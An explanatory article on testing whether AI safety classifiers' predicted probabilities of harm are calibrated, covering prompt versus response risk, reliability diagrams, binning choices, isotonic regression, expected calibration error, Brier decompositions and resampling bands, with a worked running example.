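# Testing whether safety classifiers' harm probabilities are accurate when harm is rare and outcomes are correlated

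## What does it mean for a predicted probability of harm to be calibrated?

A safety classifier, which developers also call a guard model, reads a prompt or a language model's response and outputs a probability that the text is harmful. Developers run these classifiers on what users send to a chat assistant and what it sends back. Researchers also use them to score attacks and count harmful outputs in safety tests. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often texts are actually harmful, so that about one in five texts given a probability of 0.2 are harmful.

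Most current guard models are themselves language models, fine-tuned to reply with a verdict word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and they do not output a probability directly. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual way to get one. Take the raw scores $z$ that the model assigns to the two words and rescale them so that they sum to one:

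$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, but this arithmetic doesn't ensure that it matches how often texts with that score are harmful. Measuring that frequency requires a test set, a collection of texts that each have a prediction and a harm label. The harm label is a yes-or-no verdict, made by a human or a judge model, that is treated as the outcome.

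In an invented test set, an evaluator writes 500 prompts from 50 templates and samples 20 responses to each prompt, for a total of 10,000 responses. Labellers mark 100 of them as harmful, so the prevalence (the share of items that are harmful) is 1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the classifier in this example outputs only four distinct values, although a real one would output a nearly continuous range.

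| Predicted probability of harm | Responses | Harmful responses expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8,000 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 1,200 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 700 | 35 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 45 |

The labels may also be unreliable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses in mental-health conversations agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two judge models labelled the same responses to harmful prompts and agreed on 89.1% of them. Calibration is measured against the labeller's judgement, and when harm is rare, even a small labelling error can distort the result substantially. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful would add 99 false labels to the 100 true ones above. A classifier that matched the true labels exactly would then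 seem to understate harm by about half.

### A harmful text, or a prompt that leads to one

"The probability of harm" can mean the chance that a given text is harmful or the chance that a given prompt will lead a model to produce a harmful response. In the first case, the text is fixed, and the uncertainty lies in how the classifier scores it and how a labeller will judge it. In the second, the outcome is itself random because language models sample their words, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next.

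A model's responses to the same harmful request can vary widely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without the trick wordings known as jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single response by always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% had got at least one. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling settings each, and the verdict (refuse, partly comply, comply) changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Some of those changes came from the judge rather than the model, but in the one case where Larsen's checks give a count, they attribute only a minority to the judge. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a single refusal establishes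 only that the one sampled response was safe.

Suppose one of the 500 prompts in the running example produces 2 harmful responses out of 20. A good classifier of finished text should give those two a high probability of harm and the other eighteen a low one. A predictor given only the prompt cannot distinguish the responses, so it should give all twenty a probability of 0.1, even though each response is either harmful or not.

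Treating the probability that a prompt is harmful as the probability that the response will be harmful can be a large mistake. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) at Microsoft had annotators label the prompt and the response separately in 1,250 exchanges. Roughly 850 of the prompts were harmful, and only 109 of these (12.8%) led to a harmful response. Another 32 harmful responses came from prompts labeled safe. A perfect prompt classifier that gave each of the 850 harmful prompts a probability near 1 would be calibrated for whether the prompt is harmful, but those probabilities would be nearly eight times too high as forecasts of a harmful response.

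Some recent systems are built to predict the second target. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to estimate, from the first few steps of a response, the chance that the finished response will be unsafe. The recorded outcome for each opening is the share of 16 sampled continuations that a judge model marks unsafe. The paper reports much better calibration than guards such as Llama Guard 3, but part of the gap arises because those guards label finished text instead of predicting how a response will turn out. Sixteen continuations are also few when harm is rare. If the true risk is 1%, all 16 will be safe about 85% of the time, and the recorded outcome will be zero.

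### Calibration, ranking and confidence

Write $Y$ for the harm label (1 if harmful, 0 if not) and $\hat p$ for the classifier's output. The classifier is calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that it outputs. This is a claim about groups. It concerns all the texts that share a score, and one harmful text with a score of 0.05 does not contradict it. It is also a claim about some particular population of texts, which will matter once test sets and real traffic differ.

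A calibrated classifier can still be useless. One that outputs 0.01 for each of the 10,000 responses is calibrated on them, since 1% are harmful, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to give harmful items higher scores than harmless ones. A classifier can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Squaring every probability in the table, so that 0.45 becomes about 0.20 and 0.05 becomes 0.0025, makes every number wrong but leaves discrimination unchanged, because the responses stay in the same order. The ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms as the cutoff moves, would also stay the same. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) notes that this holds for any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, and so pairs the curve with a separate plot for calibration.

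Safety benchmarks mostly reward correct verdicts, so a classifier can score well on them without being calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of current guard models and reports calibration separately for its own model. That model's expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency, is 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the widely used Qwen3Guard.

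The probability of harm can also be confused, more subtly, with the classifier's confidence in its verdict. With two classes, confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so a response with a harm probability of 0.01 gets the verdict "safe" with confidence 0.99. Liu and colleagues, like much of machine learning, define calibration on confidence, so that nine in ten verdicts given with confidence 0.9 should be correct. This is a weaker requirement than calibrated harm probabilities. Suppose 100 texts have a harm probability of 0.1 and 20 of them are harmful, while another 100 have a harm probability of 0.9 and all are harmful. Every verdict has confidence 0.9 and 180 of the 200 are correct, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated by the confidence definition. But its harm probabilities are too low in both groups, and in the first, where most real traffic would fall, they are half the actual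 rate of harm.

The two quantities also warrant different actions. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, computes both. It refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43 and sends a prompt to review when its uncertainty, one minus the probability of the most likely class, reaches 0.45.

### Why the number itself has to be right

A developer might block every response whose predicted probability of harm is above some cutoff. If missing a harmful response is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a cutoff of 0.05 minimises expected loss. In general, the best cutoff $\theta$ satisfies $\theta/(1-\theta)$ = loss from a false alarm / loss from a miss. This rule assumes that responses given a probability of 0.05 are harmful 5% of the time. If the classifier's probabilities are all twice what they should be, the developer blocks responses with a true risk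 of 2.5%, even though allowing them would have a lower expected loss.

Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of total harm without any labelling. In the running example they sum to 100, which is correct. The squared probabilities give the same ranking but sum to about 22.

Human review is a less clear case. A team that can read 800 responses and takes the 800 with the highest scores needs only the ranking to choose them, but it needs calibrated probabilities to estimate how many harmful responses it will catch. Here it would expect to catch 80 of the 100, leaving 20 among the 9,200 that nobody reads. Automated systems raise the same question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first classifier that uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Anyone choosing the cutoff for such a first stage would want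 to know how much harm stays below it.

### Chance, prevalence and clusters

Even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated, observed frequencies rarely match its predictions exactly. A test set is one draw from a much larger population of possible test items, and another draw would give different counts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests treating language model evaluations in general this way. Among the 700 responses with probability 0.05, the expected number of harmful ones is 35, but if the responses are independent, about 95 draws in 100 would contain between 24 and 46. For the 8,000 responses at 0.001, the expected number is 8 and the corresponding range is 3 to 14, or from under half the predicted rate to almost twice it. This group is the largest in the test set, but its observed rate is the least precise relative to the prediction because it contains so few harmful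 responses.

In real use, harm can be much rarer than 1%. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contained indicators of suicidal thinking. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one of the first kind and five of the second. Test sets usually have far higher prevalence because their builders seek out difficult material. In the Microsoft corpus, 11.28% of responses were harmful, a rate that Hu and colleagues say does not estimate prevalence in natural traffic. OpenAI gives the same warning about the tests it published for GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026.

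The probability that a flagged text is harmful depends on how common harm is. Suppose a classifier flags 99% of harmful texts and 1% of harmless ones. In a test set with the Microsoft prevalence, a flagged text is harmful about 93% of the time. In traffic where one message in 10,000 is harmful, that falls to about 1%. A probability of 0.93 attached to the flag would therefore be calibrated on the test set but far too high for the traffic.

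A cluster is a group of test items with a common source. Evaluators routinely create clusters when they build a test set, by filling one template with different topics, paraphrasing a request, or sampling the same prompt repeatedly. If a template's wording causes a model to err on one item, the model will tend to err on many others from the same template. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every response drawn from them as a single cluster because they share a topic and a level of difficulty.

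Items in a cluster can differ in how likely they are to produce harm. Angell and colleagues generated 25 harmless-looking rewrites of each request and found that the probability of a harmful response could vary by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 0.02% to 45%. But outcomes in a cluster still tend to be similar, and the intra-cluster correlation measures how similar they are. As a result, 20 related responses provide less information than 20 unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error of the average score on one reading-comprehension test, where many questions are about the same passage.

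Published results often leave out the information needed to make this correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which counted 4 flagged prompts out of 328. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. About half of the responses to one of the flagged prompts were bad, but the card does not give the total number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful.

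In the running example, the 100 harmful responses could come from 100 different prompts, or from five prompts that each produced a harmful response on all 20 tries. The prevalence is 1% in both cases, and the total number of responses is the same. If every response were independent, a fresh test set of the same size would usually contain between 80 and 120 harmful responses. If each prompt produced either all harmful responses or none, the usual range would be 20 to 180.

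Suppose 50 of the 700 responses at 0.05 are labeled harmful, where calibration would predict 35. On a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, that group sits at 7.1%, above the diagonal line where the two are equal. If the responses were independent, a calibrated classifier would produce a count that high less than 1% of the time, so this classifier would look miscalibrated. But if the 15 extra cases all came from one prompt, they might reflect a single chance event rather than miscalibration.

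## How is a reliability diagram drawn, and how much depends on the drawing?

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of harm against the predicted probability. The classifier in the running example outputs four values, so its diagram needs only four dots. If the classifier is calibrated, the dots lie on or near the diagonal.

A guard model can output thousands of different values, most of which occur only once. The observed frequency of harm at each of those values is 0 or 1, so the plot is mostly two rows of dots. To get a usable curve, an evaluator has to group responses with similar predictions, and the choice of grouping can change the curve a great deal.

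### Sorting predictions into bins

*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2021) describes the classical way to draw a reliability diagram. Test items are grouped by predicted probability into bins of equal width between 0 and 1, often ten or fifteen. The diagram plots the share of harmful items in each bin against the bin's average prediction.

Most diagrams also have a histogram underneath that shows how many predictions fall in each part of the range. Without it, a dot looks the same whether it stands for 100 responses or 8,000. *Calibrate* (2022) notes that two diagrams can look identical even when their average errors are very different.

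Some evaluators place each dot at the centre of its bin instead of at the average prediction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) advises against this because predictions are often unevenly spread within a bin. In the running example, the first of ten equal-width bins holds all 9,900 responses with predictions of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. Their average prediction is 0.0056, so about 0.56% of them are harmful if the classifier is calibrated. A dot at the bin's centre, 0.05, would make the classifier seem to overstate harm about ninefold.

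A wide bin can also hide real errors. Suppose labellers find 30 harmful responses among those scored 0.001, where the scores predict 8, and 13 among those scored 0.05, where they predict 35. The classifier understates the risk almost fourfold at 0.001 and overstates it more than twofold at 0.05. If the 0.01 group has the expected 12, the bin contains 55 harmful responses, as predicted, and its dot lies on the diagonal. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of cancellation. A logarithmic axis would spread out the low scores but can't separate responses in the same bin.

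The usual alternative is to give every bin the same number of items. Ten bins of 1,000 show much more detail at the low end of the running example, but the top bin combines 200 responses at 0.01, all 700 at 0.05 and all 100 at 0.45. Its average prediction is 0.082, a value the classifier never outputs. If a developer blocks responses above 0.05, this bin combines the 100 blocked responses with 900 allowed ones.

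Equal-count bins have advantages when the aim is a single summary number. Nixon and colleagues found that the ranking of recalibration methods stayed more consistent with equal-count bins as the number of bins changed. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates of calibration error.

Even a small change in the number of bins can alter the diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different diagrams. The forecasts covered the 92 days from July to September 2016. The 10-bin diagram has a sharp upward spike, which they place at a forecast of about 0.25 and treat as an artifact of a bin with few forecasts. With ten bins,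 each holds only about nine days on average, and one more rainy day in a bin of nine raises the observed frequency by 11 percentage points.

Equal-count bins don't fully solve this problem, because when many forecasts share a value on a bin boundary, the diagram depends on which bin they are put in. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that this instability can persist even in large datasets. In a later paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", intentionally or not.

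### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a diagram called CORP that doesn't require choosing bins. It assumes that the true frequency of harm never falls as the predicted probability rises. Of all the curves that meet this condition, it plots the one closest to the outcomes in squared error. Fitting this curve is called isotonic regression, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does it by averaging neighbouring values that are in the wrong order.

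Suppose five responses have predictions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The algorithm starts with the outcomes as the fitted values and works from left to right, averaging neighboring values wherever they decrease. The 1 at 0.2 is followed by a 0 at 0.3, so both become 1/2. The 0 at 0.4 is below 1/2, so the algorithm pools the responses at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and assigns each of them 1/3. The fitted values are then 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which no longer decrease anywhere.

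| Predicted probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first pooling | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Final fitted value | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The diagram plots the final values against the predictions and joins them with straight lines. The flat stretch from 0.2 to 0.4 works as a bin of three responses, one of them harmful, but its edges come from the data. In the Niamey data, the European weather centre's model gives forecast probabilities in steps of 1/52. The algorithm pooled the forecasts from 21/52 to 42/52 (0.40 to 0.81) into one flat stretch, where it rained 48.1% of the time.

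CORP always produces the same curve from the same data, but a new test set would give a different one. The ends of the curve can be especially unreliable. In the example, the fitted values of 0 and 1 each depend on a single response.

In simulations with a known true curve, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that CORP's estimates had a smaller average squared error than binned estimates at every sample size, except when the true curve was nearly flat and a very small number of bins did slightly better. Their analysis also shows that a fixed number of bins is a poor choice for continuous predictions because averaging within each bin leaves an error that more data can't remove. The number of equal-count bins should grow roughly with the cube root of the sample size, which suggests about 22 bins for 10,000 responses. Posocco and Bonnefoy use the square root when they estimate average calibration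 error, which would give 100 bins.

CORP's drawback is that it can't show a real dip in the calibration curve. Suppose a guard model gives a probability of 0.3 to 1,000 responses, of which 30% are harmful. It gives 0.6 to another 1,000, mostly medical answers that sound dangerous, of which only 10% are harmful. CORP's isotonic regression pools the two groups and shows 20% for both. The classifier appears to overstate harm at 0.3, where it is exactly right, and its error at 0.6 appears to be 40 percentage points instead of 50. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, also warns that isotonic regression gives suboptimal results when the true curve isn't monotone.

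Roelofs and colleagues argue that such dips should be rare. Given unlimited data, a model trained to maximise likelihood should have a calibration curve that always rises, so they attribute most observed dips to small samples. But they assume that the test data resemble the training data. Safety evaluators often deliberately look for unfamiliar attacks, and one new attack template could produce many harmless responses with high scores. An evaluator who uses CORP could therefore also draw a coarse binned diagram to check for large dips.

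### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the binned diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\right|$$

Here $B$ is the number of bins, $N$ is the total number of items, and $n_b$ is the number of items in bin $b$. The average prediction in that bin is $\bar p_b$, and the observed frequency of harm is $\bar y_b$. ECE depends on the choice of bins, as the diagram does. In the example where errors cancelled, ECE is zero with ten equal-width bins but 0.0044 if each of the four predicted values has its own bin.

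When harm is rare, a classifier can have a low ECE even if its probabilities are wrong by a large factor. A classifier that outputs zero for every response in the running example has an ECE of 0.01, since 1% of responses are harmful. Squaring the calibrated probabilities, which reduces the predicted number of harmful responses from 100 to 22, gives an ECE of just under 0.008. Lane lists this among the weaknesses of ECE, because a prediction of 0.001 where the true rate is 0.01 is wrong by a factor of ten but adds less than 0.01 to the total.

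ECE also tends to be too high for well-calibrated classifiers. The formula takes absolute values, so chance gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. Consider a bin of 50 independent items that all have a true probability and a prediction of 0.5. The observed frequency will rarely be exactly 0.5, and the expected gap is

$$E\left|\bar y - 0.5\right| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.056$$

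With ten such bins in a test set of 500 items, a perfectly calibrated classifier still has an average ECE of 0.056. Putting all 500 items in one bin lowers the average to 0.018. Comparing ECEs from test sets of different sizes, or with different numbers of bins, can therefore be misleading.

Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias with simulated classifiers whose scores were distributed like those of real image classifiers. They studied confidence in verdicts rather than the probability of harm, but the arithmetic is the same. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, because any deviation from the diagonal counts as error. In another simulation, with predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, such measures needed more than 10,000 items to reliably detect a real root-mean-square gap of 0.02. With fewer than 500 items, they reliably detected only gaps above 0.10.

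ECE can also be too low, as the cancellation example showed. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) separates the bias due to binning from the bias due to a finite test set. Using more bins reduces the binning bias but leaves fewer items in each bin, which increases the finite-sample bias.

No estimator can remove the bias completely. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a classifier that always predicts 0.5. If the true frequency of harm is $\theta$, the calibration error is $|\theta - 0.5|$, which has a corner at $\theta = 0.5$. The expected value of any estimator computed from $n$ independent labels is a polynomial in $\theta$, and polynomials have no corners. It therefore can't equal the calibration error for every $\theta$.

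Their own method, V-ECE, is designed to err on the low side. It fits a recalibration model on four-fifths of the test set and uses it to guess, for each remaining item, whether the true frequency of harm is above or below the prediction $p$. The item then contributes $y - p$ if the guess is above and $p - y$ if it is below, where $y$ is the outcome. On average, an item contributes the distance between the true frequency and $p$ if the guess is right, and the negative of that distance if it is wrong. The estimate therefore can't exceed the true error on average, apart from a small effect of rounding negative estimates up to zero.

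Berta and colleagues tested 17 methods on 176 two-class classifiers, with labels drawn from known calibration curves. Most methods that fit a curve to the same data they evaluate, as ordinary ECE does, overestimated the average gap in 69–98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13–34%. The default version's estimate was typically 84% of the true gap, so a low V-ECE is weaker evidence of good calibration than it may seem.

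### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster minimises the expected score by reporting the true probability. But the score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues separate the two by comparing the original predictions with two alternatives. One is the set of values fitted by isotonic regression, and the other is a constant prediction equal to the prevalence in the test set. The score then splits exactly:

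$$\text{Brier} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration is how much the score improves when the fitted values replace the original predictions. Discrimination is how much better the fitted values score than a constant prediction of the prevalence, $\bar y$. Uncertainty is the constant prediction's score, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, which doesn't depend on the classifier.

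The five responses from the earlier example have a Brier score of 0.230. The fitted values 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1 score 0.133, and a constant 0.4 scores 0.240. Miscalibration is therefore 0.230 − 0.133 = 0.097, discrimination is 0.240 − 0.133 = 0.107, and uncertainty is the constant's score, 0.240.

For the rain forecasts at Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues report these values:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
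|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Climate-based reference | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Weather model with statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The uncorrected weather model did worse than a constant forecast, which would have scored 0.244. But it discriminated between wet and dry days better than its corrected version did, so its main problem was calibration. The last two forecasts were about equally well calibrated, and the purely statistical one scored better because it discriminated better.

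An older version of this split, by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, uses the observed frequency at each distinct predicted value instead of isotonic regression. The two versions agree when there are few distinct values and the observed frequency rises with the predicted value. But if every prediction is different, each observed frequency is just that item's outcome. As Lane points out, the miscalibration term then equals the whole Brier score, so the split is uninformative.

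When harm is rare, Brier scores are small and close together. In the running example, the constant prediction scores 0.0099, the calibrated classifier is expected to score 0.0078, and squaring its probabilities raises its expected score only to 0.0086. The logarithmic score, which is $-\log p$ when harm occurs and $-\log(1-p)$ when it doesn't, is more sensitive to errors in small probabilities, but it can be too sensitive. Among four sets of solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compare, the Korean space weather agency's had nearly the lowest miscalibration by the Brier score (0.007) but an infinite logarithmic score. A single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 is enough to make the logarithmic score infinite.

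The miscalibration term can't be negative either, so it also tends to be above zero for a calibrated classifier. In the running example, with independent responses, chance alone produces an average miscalibration term of about 0.00003 and an average ECE, with one bin per value, of about 0.0014. In the earlier case, the group at 0.05 had 50 harmful responses instead of 35, a count that chance alone would rarely produce. If the other three groups match their predictions exactly, the miscalibration term is still about 0.00003 and ECE is 0.0015. Both are close to their chance averages because those averages include chance gaps in all four groups. The diagram shows which group is off, but it needs a band around the diagonal to show how far off chance alone could put it.

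## How do resampling bands test calibration?

Suppose that 50 of the 700 responses scored 0.05 in the running example are harmful, where the scores predict 35. To see whether chance could explain the gap, an evaluator can simulate many test sets in which the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, and measure how far the plotted frequencies fall from the diagonal. Bröcker and Smith (2007) introduced this method for weather forecasts in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*. The method draws a vertical bar for each bin, and the bars together form a consistency band.

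### Simulating a calibrated classifier

For a test set of $N$ items, consistency resampling works like this:

1. Draw $N$ predictions at random from the $N$ in the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. For each prediction $p$ drawn, flip a simulated coin that lands on "harmful" with probability $p$.
3. Sort the simulated items into the original bins and calculate the share of harmful items in each.
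4. Repeat the first three steps many times.
5. In each bin, take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated shares as the ends of a 90% band.

The first step accounts for the different numbers of items a new test set would put in each bin. The R function *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts* implements the method. It runs 500 simulations by default and draws 95% bands.

Take a bin of 200 items that all have a prediction of 0.1. The simulated test sets have 20 harmful items in this bin on average, with a standard deviation of

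$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 4.2$$

The 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated counts are 13 and 27 harmful items, so the 90% band runs from about 0.065 to 0.135. Because counts are whole numbers, the band holds about 92% of the simulated counts.

The same calculation for the running example, with the size of each group held fixed, gives these bands:

| Predicted probability | Responses | Harmful responses expected | 90% band (count) | 90% band (rate) |
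|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8,000 | 8 | 4 to 13 | 0.05% to 0.16% |
| 0.01 | 1,200 | 12 | 7 to 18 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 700 | 35 | 26 to 45 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 0.45 | 100 | 45 | 37 to 53 | 37% to 53% |

Fifty harmful responses at 0.05 make a rate of 7.1%, which is outside the band.

This simulation doesn't use the real harm labels, so an evaluator can compute the band before paying anyone to label the responses. The evaluator can then check in advance whether a test set of the planned size could reveal an error large enough to matter.

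For a CORP diagram, the evaluator fits a new isotonic curve to each simulated test set and takes percentiles of the curves at each predicted value. The software that Dimitriadis and colleagues provide resamples only for smaller test sets. Above 5,000 items, its default settings always compute the consistency band from a large-sample formula instead. The formula depends on how many distinct values the classifier outputs. With only a few, the band's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many items. With continuous outputs, the width shrinks with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many.

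The evaluator can also use simulated test sets to test calibration with a summary number, such as ECE or the miscalibration term of the Brier score. The share of simulated sets in which the number is at least as large as in the real set is a P-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the classifier is calibrated. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2025) describes a test of this kind for the miscalibration term. This comparison accounts for the upward bias in these numbers because the simulated values have the same bias. But a single number can miss an error in one group. The 50 harmful responses at 0.05 barely raised ECE above its chance average, so a test based on ECE would not detect the error.

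### Bands around the estimated curve

A consistency band shows how far chance could move the plotted points if the classifier were calibrated. If the classifier isn't calibrated, a confidence band, which is a range around the estimated curve, shows what the true harm frequencies might be. For example, if 50 of 700 responses with a predicted harm probability of 5% are harmful, a 90% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 8.7%, so the true rate is probably between 1.1 and 1.7 times the prediction.

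There are two common ways to make a confidence band by resampling. In the ordinary bootstrap, the evaluator resamples items, keeping each prediction with its label, and re-estimates the curve from each new sample. CORP's method treats the fitted isotonic values as the true probabilities, draws new outcomes with those probabilities, and refits the curve to them.

Dimitriadis and colleagues checked 90% bands of both kinds on 1,000 simulated test sets for each of several settings. Coverage was generally accurate or slightly too high, especially in large samples. That is good evidence for the consistency bands, but there are a few reasons not to lean on it too hard:

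- The coverage rates are averages over all the predicted values, so a band could do badly at some values and make up for it at others.
- The simulated classifiers were all calibrated, so these simulations don't show how well the confidence bands work for a classifier that is not.
- The events were common. The three distributions of predictions imply average probabilities of about 0.19, 0.5 and 0.6, compared with 0.01 in the running example.

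The paper's supplementary simulations, based on real datasets from fields such as meteorology and economics, gave similar results.

The ordinary bootstrap fails for isotonic regression when predictions are continuous, although it works for the frequency of harm in a fixed bin, which is a plain average, if the bin contains enough harmful items. In *Bootstrapping the Grenander estimator* (2008), Kosorok proved the failure for a close relative of isotonic regression. The Grenander estimator fits a density curve that never rises, and the bootstrap distribution of its error doesn't converge to the true one as the sample grows.

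In *Generative modeling for the bootstrap*, Tran, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how bad the failure can be for isotonic regression itself. They simulated data in which the true curve was the diagonal, built bootstrap intervals for the curve's value at 0.5, and counted how often the intervals contained that value over 500 repetitions.

| Sample size | Ordinary bootstrap, nominal 90% | Ordinary bootstrap, nominal 95% | Smoothed bootstrap, nominal 90% |
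|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.4% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 2,000 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 91.2% |
| 3,000 | 70.0% | 76.2% | 89.4% |

The outcomes in this simulation were continuous with very little noise, so the exact figures may not apply to yes-or-no harm labels, but the cause of the bootstrap's failure does. Isotonic regression pools the data into blocks whose edges depend on the data, so how much the estimate varies at a point depends on the shape of the true curve near that point, where it is smooth. The bootstrap redraws from the observed data, which are jagged at that scale, so it tends to reproduce the accidental blocks of the original sample. *Bootstrap-Assisted Inference for Generalized Grenander-type Estimators* (2023) traces the failure entirely to this lack of smoothness and proposes a bootstrap that corrects only that part. The smoothed bootstrap in the table instead redraws from a smoothed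 version of the data. Kosorok mentions another remedy, redrawing far fewer items than the test set contains, without replacement. This is valid in theory but needs a very large test set.

CORP's confidence bands may have the same weakness, because they take their probabilities from the isotonic fit, which is a series of steps. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by CORP's first author and others, cites *Inconsistency of bootstrap* (2010) for the finding that resampling schemes are inconsistent for isotonic regression. It therefore seems reasonable to treat these bands as approximate when a guard model's output is continuous. Consistency bands avoid the problem because their simulated outcomes come from the diagonal, which is smooth and known exactly. The problem also doesn't arise when a classifier outputs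 only a few values whose true frequencies clearly differ, because isotonic regression then usually returns the ordinary average for each value.

### One point at a time, or the whole curve

The bands so far are pointwise, which means that the 90% applies to each bin or predicted value separately. A reader who looks at a whole diagram is making many comparisons at once. With ten independent bins, a calibrated classifier stays inside all ten 90% bars with probability

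$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

So about two in three calibrated classifiers would have at least one point outside the band. In the running example, whole-number counts make each bar slightly too wide, and a calibrated classifier would have at least one of its four groups outside about 29% of the time.

A simultaneous band contains the whole curve at the stated rate. The simplest way to get one is to divide the permitted error among the bins. For ten bins and an overall rate of 90%, each bar must cover 99%, and the bar for 200 items at 0.1 widens from 0.065–0.135 to roughly 0.05–0.16. With four groups, each bar must cover 97.5%, and the 50 harmful responses at 0.05 would still be just outside.

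In a CORP diagram, estimates at neighbouring predictions share items and tend to move together, so multiplying their coverage rates understates the chance that the whole curve stays inside a pointwise band. That chance is still lower than the band's stated rate.

A diagram that stays inside its consistency band, whether pointwise or simultaneous, doesn't show that the classifier is calibrated, because a miscalibrated classifier can stay inside too, especially when there is little data. Suppose the true rate of harm among items with a prediction of 0.1 is 0.15. With 200 such items, the observed frequency falls inside the pointwise 90% band about 32% of the time. With 50 items, the band widens to 0.04–0.18, and the frequency falls inside it about 79% of the time.

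No real classifier is perfectly calibrated, so a test of perfect calibration will reject even a very good one if the test set is large enough.

### Honest bands and the inverted test

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues propose a simultaneous confidence band that deals with both problems. Write $c(x)$ for the true frequency of harm among items with prediction $x$. Their band has a lower limit $L(x)$ and an upper limit $U(x)$ such that

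$$P\big(L(x) \le c(x) \le U(x) \text{ for every } x\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% band. They call the band honest because this holds at every sample size, without a large-sample approximation. It requires independent outcomes and a calibration curve that never falls as the prediction rises, which is the same assumption about shape that CORP makes.

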